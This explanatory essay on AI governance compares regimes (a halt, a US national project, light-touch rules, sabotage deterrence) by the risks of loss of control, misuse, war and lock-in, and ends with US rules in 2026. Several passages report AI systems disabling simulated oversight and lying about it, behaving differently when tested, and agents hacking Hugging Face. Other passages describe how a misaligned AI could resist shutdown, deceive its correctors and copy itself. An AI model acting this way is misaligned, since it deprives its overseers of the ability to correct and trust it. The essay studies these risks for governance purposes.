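# Judging AI governance by four catastrophes: loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in

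## The four catastrophes and how each could come about

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, agreements and threats that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, which together make up a regime. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. Governments could let private companies build these systems, build them themselves, or agree with one another to stop development. Comparing these choices requires knowing what a regime is supposed to prevent.

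*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is an agenda of about 400 research questions, arranged around four possible futures. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in May 2025. They judged each future by the same core risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of harmful rule or values. They think the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, quite possibly in human extinction, and they favour an international halt. Readers who disagree can still use the list; someone who finds loss of control far-fetched, for example, can ask whether a regime guards against biological weapons.

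The evidence on the four catastrophes is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) examines loss of control and biological misuse at length, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It has no section on great-power war or lock-in, so for those one has to rely on international relations scholars and a small body of theoretical work about the far future.

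### Loss of control

Barnett and Scher define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that do not match humanity's collective interests. Humanity would lose its ability to influence its future for the better. This is different from, and much more serious than, a company losing control of one system for a weekend.

The path begins in training, when developers shape a modern system's goals by rewarding some outputs over others instead of writing the goals by hand. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals and limits their developers intend, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. First, the reward may be a poor measure of what developers want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson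 from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A wrong goal does little damage in a weak system but is dangerous in a strong one, because power helps with almost any goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a system is more likely to achieve whatever it is pursuing if it has resources and keeps running, so it has an incentive to resist shutdown and to deceive the people who might correct it. It could harm people without malice, for instance by using up resources that they need. The final step is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Such a system could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it switched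 on, and Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control, each of which is open to doubt. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy them with the access and permissions to do harm. Some experts hold that AI will never acquire the capabilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, and still others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Bengio and colleagues do not try to settle the disagreement. They describe the likelihood of loss of control as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme.

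On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though some models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory settings and then made false statements about it. Companies have since replaced those models with stronger ones. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reported that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which makes good test results less reassuring. They also cited investigations of that summer's hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. None of this shows that disempowerment is likely. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. That share is high, but it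 reflects opinion on a question with little direct evidence.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts as loss of control both cases where AI systems actively undermine human control and cases where people passively cede it. In a passive case, a society might hand over one decision after another until it could no longer take them back, even though no AI system had sought power. Barnett and Scher's definition fits such cases awkwardly because it stresses AI pursuing goals.

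### Misuse

In a misuse catastrophe, malicious or incautious people cause catastrophic harm with AI, deliberately or by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda uses the phrase "malicious or reckless actors". Because the AI does what its user wants, making it more obedient to the user does not protect against misuse and may make things worse.

Biological weapons are the standard example of misuse. Someone wants to kill many people but lacks the skill. An AI model explains the procedures, adapts them to the available equipment and finds the fault when an experiment fails. The person must still obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen, and public health defences must fail to contain it.

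AI clearly helps with the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Experts disagree about whether lack of knowledge was ever the main obstacle. Some think most beginners would still be unable to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and perform delicate procedures. Early trials found little or no difference between people who had an AI model and people who had only the internet, but the samples were small and the models are now obsolete. A more recent trial, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially on stand-in tasks.

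Better experiments are hard to run because weapons treaties and national security law obstruct direct tests of how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Researchers instead measure how much it helps with harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how far the results apply to weapons. They also disagree about whether AI most helps beginners who could not otherwise start or trained people who could now work faster.

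Access to a capability matters as much as the capability itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and work unobserved, and nobody can recall the model after its release. Specialised biological software raises the same problem. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found high misuse potential in 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools, 61.5 per cent of which were fully open source. Another study they cite found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 tools.

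### War

The third criterion is AI-related conflict between great powers that causes catastrophic harm. Much of the argument depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor can effectively challenge its holder. AI might produce such a lead quickly through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development.

Suppose a government believes that its rival is close to that point. Until now it has relied on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack, because it could retaliate even after a surprise strike. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that very advanced AI could locate the government's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. If the government expects this, it has a reason to act while its deterrent still works. It might start with cyberattacks on the rival's AI programme, then strike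 data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that a state might persuade itself that a limited pre-emptive attack would lead only to a limited war.

They also point out that people who urge a state to race to superintelligence assume the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, it is also the best reason a rival could have to attack before the project finishes.

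Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but list several reasons to doubt that it is likely. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might not work. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like a harmless computing project. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to erode any lead before it becomes decisive.

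I find these doubts weighty

A defence minister might still want the option of a strike, and even a mistaken fear can start a war. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war, as a sign of what states may do to avoid a rival's decisive advantage. Uncertainty can also favour peace. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), adversaries who merely suspect that the United States would abuse such an advantage are easier to reassure than those who are sure of it, and credible commitments might keep them from attacking.

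War could also start without any deliberate decision to prevent a rival's rise. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each think they would win. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Smaller wars may matter too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers the hypotheses that such wars make great-power war more likely and add to the harm from loss of control. A criterion that names only great powers could miss the smaller conflicts that lead to a larger catastrophe.

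### Lock-in

Lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become fixed for a very long time. Barnett and Scher's example is a stable, global authoritarian regime. Dictatorships have tended to end, so anyone who argues that AI could lock one in has to explain what AI would change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed account of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not depend on superintelligence. They observe that past states lost their stability through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and internal rebellion.

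Of these, rebellion matters most here. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, and a coup can succeed when those people join it or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did their work, the ruler would no longer need their cooperation, and strikes and mutinies would lose their force. Surveillance would also become affordable. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that about ten dollars an hour could already rent at least as much computing power as a human brain probably uses, so a rich regime could have an AI watch each citizen full-time.

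AI systems need not die, so a regime run by them would not need successors. It could store its values digitally in many places, and the chance that random damage corrupts a majority of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Simple redundancy can protect computation in a similar way with modestly more operations, roughly *w* log *w* for a task that would otherwise take *w*. A harder problem is that AI systems keep learning, which might shift their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems to earlier versions, letting fresh copies judge new situations, and taking majority votes. They conclude that an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could keep to its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

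Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible but say little about how probable it is, and they are less sure of the steps on alignment and drifting values than of those on storage and defence. They also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer, which counts against the idea that mortality is what brings dictators down. Before their paper appeared, Holden Karnofsky had written on his blog Cold Takes that lock-in was a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century, and had called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Their paper supplies much of the engineering detail that his treatment lacked. Whether anyone would gain the necessary dominance, and want to use it this way, remains largely a matter of judgement.

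For governance, the mechanism of lock-in matters more than the million-year figures, because a tyranny that nobody could remove for three centuries would be bad enough. The criterion covers only harmful lock-in, since people might reasonably want to make some basic human rights permanent.

### Harms with and without a way back

Barnett and Scher include catastrophes that fall short of extinction, and these differ in whether people could recover. An engineered epidemic or a nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors able to rebuild and choose differently, although the worst cases might leave no survivors. Loss of control and lock-in remove the means of recovery by definition, because people would no longer have the power to correct their mistake in the first case or vote out the regime in the second.

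An outcome can be irreversible without being catastrophic, however. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems as "not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a rogue program that nobody could delete but that could do little damage would be a permanent nuisance. The gravest cases are those that cause great harm that cannot be undone.

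### What worsens the risks and what reduces them

Barnett and Scher name three factors that worsen the risks and four that reduce them. In their list, they explicitly link only proliferation to particular catastrophes. Most of the other links in the table follow from the causal paths above.

| Factor | Effect | Catastrophes it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Worsens | Loss of control, because developers have less time for caution and alignment research; war, because rivals fear falling behind |
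| Proliferation (the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors) | Worsens | Misuse, because terrorists and rogue states gain access; loss of control, because more developers make a coordinated pause harder |
| Dangerous new technology | Worsens | Misuse, through new weapons; war, if those weapons undermine nuclear deterrence |
| Global cooperation | Reduces | War and loss of control, by easing the race |
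| Security against theft of models and algorithms | Reduces | Misuse, by limiting proliferation; loss of control and war, by keeping extra competitors out of the race |
| Ability to slow down or halt | Reduces | Loss of control above all; misuse, if governments can also stop dangerous projects |
| Alignment research | Reduces | Loss of control |

Racing is hard to stop because it can look rational to each participant. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares it to the Cold War, when neither side wanted the danger but both kept building weapons for fear of falling behind. A leader who believes that holding back means a 99 per cent chance of losing a war may accept some risk of extinction instead. Cooperation helps by changing what each side expects the other to do.

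The ability to halt has a more physical basis because frontier training depends on compute. The term covers both the specialised chips used for AI and the number of operations they perform. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which governments could find, count and switch off. If developers learned to train such a model with far fewer chips, governments would be less able to halt training.

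Lock-in hardly appears in the table, which is a gap. The worsening factors omit concentration of power, although it is the first step on the path to lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe. The alignment research that keeps AI from seizing power could also contribute to lock-in. A ruler who wanted to replace human soldiers and officials would need AI systems that reliably followed orders, and this research would help to supply them.

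## How a regime is scored, and what the scores leave out

Once the paths to catastrophe are clear, a regime can be judged by how many of them it blocks. Barnett and Scher rated each of their four futures as low, mid or high risk for each catastrophe.

In the favoured future, countries first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They later use it to halt frontier development. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. In the light-touch scenario, which is close to the present arrangement, governments mostly leave private developers alone. In the threat of sabotage scenario, great powers hold back one another's AI development by threatening to wreck it.

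| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, which they say follow mainly from the general description of each scenario. They speak for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for the institute as a whole. The table has no row for a verified slowdown that stops short of a halt. It also has no row for wide release backed by stronger defences, which they discuss as a variant of light-touch.

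The three words are vague. Barnett and Scher define risk as likelihood and severity combined, so "low" could mean a small chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a lesser one. The table also gives no probabilities or time period. The period matters because a halt might last for decades. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe over thirty years would be small, but a 2 per cent chance each year would add up to about 45 per cent over the same period.

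Some comparisons between regimes don't depend on which catastrophe matters most. The halt does at least as well as every other regime in all four columns, so it comes first under any weighting. Threat of sabotage does at least as well as the national project in all four. Only the position of light-touch depends on the weights. It does better than sabotage on war but worse on loss of control and misuse. It does better than the national project on war and lock-in but worse on misuse. Anyone who disagrees with ranking the halt first therefore has to dispute the ratings or identify something important that the four columns omit.

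### The assumptions behind the ratings

Barnett and Scher make the first kind of dispute easier by listing in an appendix the assumptions readers are most likely to reject. They compiled the list from discussions with stakeholders, and they accept that their predictions and plans would change if these assumptions proved substantially wrong.

Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is a hard technical problem that may take decades of dedicated work to solve. They also expect AI capable of catastrophe within years or decades, and expect AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than ten years. That would leave developers too little time to solve alignment, so a regime that lets development run ahead gets a "high" for loss of control. For the same reason, they think nobody can win a race to superintelligence. A misaligned system would kill everyone regardless of which country built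 it, so an American victory would be about as bad as a Chinese one. Someone who expects alignment to be manageable will care a great deal about who wins.

They also assume that defences will often fail against weapons developed with AI, especially biological ones. They apply this assumption to attacks by other states as well as by terrorists, so they doubt that a world with many AI powers could be stable. The "high" score for misuse under light-touch depends heavily on this assumption.

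The ratings for war depend on assumptions about how governments will behave. Barnett and Scher assume that the US government will come to take advanced AI seriously and might use it to seek a decisive strategic advantage, and that China will notice and might threaten war in response. They also assume that such an advantage is not trivially easy to get, but that a national project could succeed. A reader who expected China to stay passive, or who thought the advantage unattainable, would find the "high" rating for war too severe.

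Barnett and Scher treat the feasibility of a halt as their most important assumption. It must be politically possible for enough countries to agree on a long-term halt, and technically possible to enforce it by controlling compute, monitoring its use and restricting some kinds of research. Unlike their other assumptions, this one does not affect the ratings, because the "low" scores describe a halt that is already in place and working. Barnett and Scher record the difficulty of achieving a halt in a separate list of pros and cons, which describes the halt as "difficult to implement" and light-touch as easy, since it is the default.

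### Passing every test or adding up points

There are two common ways to turn a regime's ratings into a verdict, and they can disagree. One is to set requirements, so that a regime that fails any of them fails overall, however well it does elsewhere. The other is a weighted score, which assigns points to each criterion and adds them up, so a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another.

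If any "high" score counts as a failure, only the halt passes. If "mid" counts as a failure too, nothing passes, because no regime does better than "mid" on lock-in. Much therefore depends on the threshold, and a three-step scale offers few to choose from. Barnett and Scher lean towards such a requirement. They want to avoid any strategy that imposes a substantial risk of catastrophe, and they call the risk unacceptable in every future except the halt.

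If each "low" gets no points, each "mid" one and each "high" two, the halt scores 1, sabotage 4, and light-touch and the national project 6 each. Fewer points are better. Because the last two tie, their ranking depends entirely on how the catastrophes are weighted. Counting war twice puts the national project last, by 8 points to 7, while counting misuse twice puts light-touch last, by 8 to 6.

Adding up points for each catastrophe is also a poor way to score a regime, because a low risk of bioterrorism doesn't make up for a nuclear war. It makes more sense to ask how likely the regime is to avoid all four catastrophes. This still treats avoiding each one as a requirement, but lets the score reflect degrees of risk.

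### An illustration with invented numbers

To see how the ratings combine, let "low" stand for a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, "mid" for 10 per cent and "high" for 30 per cent. These figures are made up. They come from no study, and Barnett and Scher do not endorse them. If the four catastrophes are independent, so that the occurrence of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of avoiding all of them is

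(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × (1 − *p*₄),

where each *p* is the chance of one catastrophe. For the national project this is 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 34 per cent.

| Regime | Avoids all four, if independent | Possible range without independence | Avoids loss of control and lock-in, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | 85% | 84–90% | 88% |
| Threat of sabotage | 56% | 48–70% | 81% |
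| Light-touch | 40% | 20–70% | 63% |
| US national project | 34% | 8–70% | 49% |

Moderate risks compound quickly. A regime rated "mid" on everything would avoid all four catastrophes only about 66 per cent of the time.

The order of the bottom two regimes depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. If "low" meant 5 per cent and "mid" 20 per cent, with "high" still at 30, the national project would overtake light-touch by 33 per cent to 31. Changing an assumption about the risks themselves can matter more. If defences proved strong enough to reduce misuse under light-touch from "high" to "low", its total would rise from 40 to 56 per cent, level with sabotage. If instead alignment proved easy enough to make loss of control "low" under every regime, sabotage would reach 61 per cent, light-touch 56 and the national project 47. The halt would stay at 85, but the benefits lost by delay, which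 none of these figures include, would then count more heavily against it.

Assuming that the four catastrophes are independent is convenient but probably wrong. Racing and proliferation each worsen more than one catastrophe, so a world that suffers one was probably in danger of another. One catastrophe might also cause the next, as when a government at war deploys AI systems that it would otherwise have tested for longer. If bad outcomes cluster in the same worlds, more worlds escape all of them, and the true figure is higher than the one in the table's first column.

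Catastrophes can also exclude one another. If an AI system had taken power from humanity, for example, no dictator would have power to entrench. If no two catastrophes can occur together, the chance of at least one is the sum of their probabilities. For the national project that sum is 92 per cent, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of avoiding them all. At the other extreme, the less likely catastrophes happen only when the most likely one does, and the chance of avoiding them all is 70 per cent. The second column gives these limits for each regime. The halt's range lies above all the others, so it ranks first however the catastrophes depend on one another. The other three ranges overlap widely, so their order under the assumption of independence should be given little weight.

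### The chance that a regime can be established

The most important thing the four ratings omit is that a government may not achieve the regime it chooses. It can only attempt a halt, for example, and the attempt may fail. The illustration has so far compared regimes without accounting for this.

If an attempt at a halt succeeds with probability *q*, and failure leaves the world with light-touch regulation, the overall chance of avoiding all four catastrophes is 85*q* + 40(1 − *q*) per cent. That exceeds the 56 per cent for sabotage only when *q* is above about 35 per cent. Someone who thinks the attempt has a one in ten chance of success should therefore prefer sabotage, even if they agree with every rating in Barnett and Scher's table. But attempting a halt is better than the national project even if the attempt is certain to fail, because light-touch regulation gives a 40 per cent chance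 of avoiding all four catastrophes and the national project gives 34.

The threshold depends on what happens after a failure. If a collapsed agreement led to a national project instead, trying for an agreement would need a 43 per cent chance of success to beat sabotage. Negotiators might also have wasted years that a more cautious developer could have used to build defences.

Like a halt, deterrence by sabotage might fail. Barnett and Scher list "ambiguous stability" among its drawbacks. If deterrence had an even chance of holding and otherwise gave way to light-touch, an attempt at a halt would need only about an 18 per cent chance of success to match it. Barnett and Scher also call light-touch untenable and expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, so that fallback is unlikely to last.

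Nobody has a good estimate of *q*. Much of the dispute over a halt is about this number, and a table of ratings for working regimes only cannot help settle it.

### Counting only what cannot be undone

The scores so far count each catastrophe equally, although people might recover from many wars and epidemics but could not recover from losing control of AI. Soon after the agenda appeared, a reader who had seen only its summary and table objected that it did not distinguish between these two levels of harm. The table made every option except a halt seem equally unacceptable. But policymakers may have to accept more of one risk to reduce another, so they need to know which harms are permanent.

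The respondent agreed that the agenda merges the two, and said separate columns would let readers decide which risks to put first. People who care most about the long-term future should probably treat loss of control as the worst, perhaps followed by lock-in, then misuse and war. The respondent also doubted that the right decision-makers were close to making such trade-offs, so defended lumping the risks together in public, but acknowledged that this might be a mistake.

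Counting only loss of control and lock-in changes the illustration's results substantially, as the last column of the table shows. The halt's lead over sabotage shrinks from 29 percentage points to 7, because war, where sabotage does worst, is no longer counted. The gap between light-touch and the national project grows from 6 points to 14.

The effect on feasibility is even larger. With light-touch again as the fallback, an attempt at a halt now needs about a 71 per cent chance of success to beat sabotage, up from 35 per cent. This is awkward for people who support a halt because extinction is so much worse than other disasters. On these numbers, the more exclusively a person cares about irreversible harm, the better sabotage looks compared with a halt that may not happen.

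That result should be treated with caution, though, because it assumes that deterrence holds and that people could recover from the wars it might cause. Some wars and engineered epidemics might leave no survivors, and a great-power war could hasten a careless deployment of AI or help a dictatorship entrench itself. Dropping whole columns is a crude way to allow for severity. A better table would split misuse and war into cases that people could recover from and cases they could not. Readers can't make that split themselves, because each of Barnett and Scher's ratings combines likelihood with severity.

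### Rankings that depend on conditions

Barnett and Scher's ratings hold only if their assumptions do. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Martin and colleagues at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead examines which strategy would be best under different sets of assumptions. Barnett and Scher name it as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own.

Martin and colleagues compare three strategies. In cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers a lead, which they use to build and spread defensive technology. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over AI development and tries to become dominant. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier development to gain time. Strategic advantage corresponds roughly to the national project, and the moratorium to the halt. Cooperative development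 has no exact counterpart in Barnett and Scher's table, since it involves more regulation than light-touch and relies more on defence.

Their ranking depends on how soon AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, and on how difficult alignment is. Under five years counts as a short timeline and over twenty as a long one. Alignment difficulty is rated from 1 to 10. Current techniques are enough at levels 1 to 3, and experimental techniques, such as probing a model's internal workings, would be enough at levels 4 to 7. From level 8 up, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

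| Alignment | Short time until advanced AI | Long time until advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium, depending on how hard alignment is | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Cooperative development, if the time is long enough |

If there is plenty of time, ordinary regulation can adapt and researchers can work on alignment, so there is less need for drastic measures. If time is short and alignment is easy, the main danger is that rivals or terrorists obtain powerful AI, which a dominant government might prevent. If time is short and alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who builds powerful AI first, because nobody can control it.

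Because this ranking is conditional, people who agree on the four catastrophes can still support opposite regimes. Someone may support a national project because they expect alignment to be easy and advanced AI to arrive soon, not because they are indifferent to extinction.

The analysis has its own weakness, because nobody knows which cell of the table the world is in. One critic argued that even a modest probability of hard alignment should favour a moratorium, since misalignment would do so much more harm than delay. Defenders of the analysis conceded that a moratorium would probably do better once uncertainty was taken into account, but added that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome. A cautious developer might give up its lead, and somebody else might then build a misaligned system that the cautious developer could have prepared a defence against.

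Martin and colleagues also address feasibility only partially. They assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle, and that a reader starts out roughly indifferent between them, which they admit is unrealistic. Separately from the ranking, they judge cooperative development the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest.

Barnett and Scher also consider how easily governments could change course. They diagram the possible transitions between regimes, but their ratings do not take these into account. Cooperative development can lead to a moratorium or to a national drive for advantage. The national drive is much harder to reverse, because it intensifies the race and damages the trust that cooperation needs. Governments could relax a moratorium into cooperative development, but if chips had kept improving during it, AI might then advance very rapidly. A regime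 with mediocre ratings may be worth choosing if governments could later move to a better one, while a regime with good ratings may be hard to leave.

### Scoring policy documents

Two instruments published in the summer of 2026 score AI policy more systematically. Both start from what governments have written down, which makes them easier to check than ratings of imagined futures but also limits what they can show.

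*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) presents software that measures how much a policy text emphasises each of five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each subject has a rubric of weighted items, 31 in all. Testing requirements, for example, make up 25 per cent of the safety score, and whistleblower protection makes up 10 per cent.

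The software cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage, and the definition of each rubric item, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares each passage's list with each item's list and keeps the best-matching passage for each item. A long document therefore gets credit for a relevant clause even if the rest is about something else, but a single stray passage can also inflate its score.

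A high score means only that the text discusses a subject. Carvão and colleagues warn that the method does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption. A law that exempts developers from safety testing could therefore score well on safety testing. The scores are not intended to measure whether a policy is effective or desirable.

The evidence that the scores are reliable is mixed. The researchers had sorted 91 model policies into the five subjects, and the software gave the highest score to the subject they had chosen for 73 of them (about 80 per cent). This was an easy test, because they had used the same documents to help develop the rubrics. The software also does not separate safety clearly from national security. Across the 20 policies they had filed under safety, the average score was slightly higher for national security (54.7)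 than for safety (53.3). They attribute this to a real overlap, since both rubrics cover cybersecurity. The general pattern of overlapping subjects appeared again when they applied the software to 883 further documents.

When analysts ask commercial chatbots to score a bill, scores from different models are not comparable. Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same rubric and instructions. On national security, the AI provisions of a US defence authorisation act scored about 71 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 39 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 60 with the researchers' own software. There is no correct score to check these figures against.

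The weights are also a matter of judgement. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 specialists, who found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. The researchers instead relied on comments about priorities and on patterns in the documents, and they published their code so others could substitute different weights.

The second instrument, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026), relies on human evaluators. They score all of a country's official AI policies as they stood on a fixed date, because a single famous law can give a false picture. The 25 criteria fall into five categories: risk governance and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and socioeconomic benefit. Evaluators break each criterion into narrower questions and score each question from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision), citing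 the text that justifies the score. If they can't establish whether a provision exists, they mark the question as not scorable, so that a country doesn't lose points just because its documents are hard to find or translate.

Prabhakar and colleagues average the answers within each criterion and the criteria within each category. By default they then give the five categories equal weight, so the total is

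*S* = 0.2 × (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃ + *C*₄ + *C*₅),

where each *C* is a category's average. Anyone who prefers other weights must declare them before scoring begins and report the default result as well, which stops an evaluator from adjusting the weights until a favoured country wins.

They have not yet applied the instrument to a complete national collection, so its reliability is untested. Their only worked scores are for legal force, on which the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance a 2. But the protocol tells evaluators to score independently and measure their agreement before discussing their differences. Barnett and Scher's table would also benefit from independent scoring. Several people with different views on alignment could rate the four regimes separately, and their disagreements would show which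 ratings are contentious.

Neither instrument could replace that table, however. Both cover some of the same topics, such as testing and human oversight of AI systems, and Prabhakar and colleagues also ask about misuse and the ability to pause or retire a dangerous system. But neither has a criterion for whether a policy makes great-power war more or less likely. Both also rely on published documents, which would leave out much of a regime of mutual sabotage.

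Weighting the categories equally causes the same problem as adding up points. A country that scored 5 in four categories and 1 in risk governance and safety, meaning it had no relevant provisions there, would get a total of 4.2 out of 5. It would rank above a country that scored 4 in every category. Prabhakar and colleagues are aware of this danger and advise readers to start with the category results instead of the total. For a government worried about catastrophe, a minimum score for risk governance and safety would be a better safeguard than that advice.

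## Light regulation of private developers

In late 2026 private companies still decide which frontier models to train, when to release them and when to stop. Governments have added disclosure requirements, plans for outside audits and the threat of fines. This is close to the light-touch scenario, which Barnett and Scher rated as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium risk for war and lock-in. Since they wrote in May 2025, most of these rules have taken effect and AI agents have broken out of their developers' tests and into other organisations' computers, so their ratings can now be compared with events.

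### The rules in late 2026

The earliest rules were safety policies that the companies wrote themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that these policies also commit the companies to withholding a model if the safeguards are missing, and name the body that makes that decision. But the policies deal almost entirely with prevention. For example, they contain no plan for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further.

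The main federal document in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to keep them from hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and it leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves.

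At the White House that day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the accord's text leaves room for later regulation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

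Later, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same January date. A company that chooses its own auditor may still control what the auditor sees. Barnett and Scher list several ways a developer could weaken an evaluation, such as making little effort to bring out a dangerous capability, giving outsiders a weaker version of the model, or leaving out key results.

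The federal government has also sought to examine the models more closely. An executive order in June told officials to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, as a congressman explained at a hearing transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report is due in early February 2027.

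Binding American rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress may override these laws, though two attempts have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a third proposal. Their draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models and, in return, put federal duties on developers with annual revenue above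 $500 million.

Those duties were fairly strict. Licensed auditors would visit every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, and companies could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action. That threshold is far below the catastrophes Barnett and Scher have in mind, so the law would also cover many lesser disasters.

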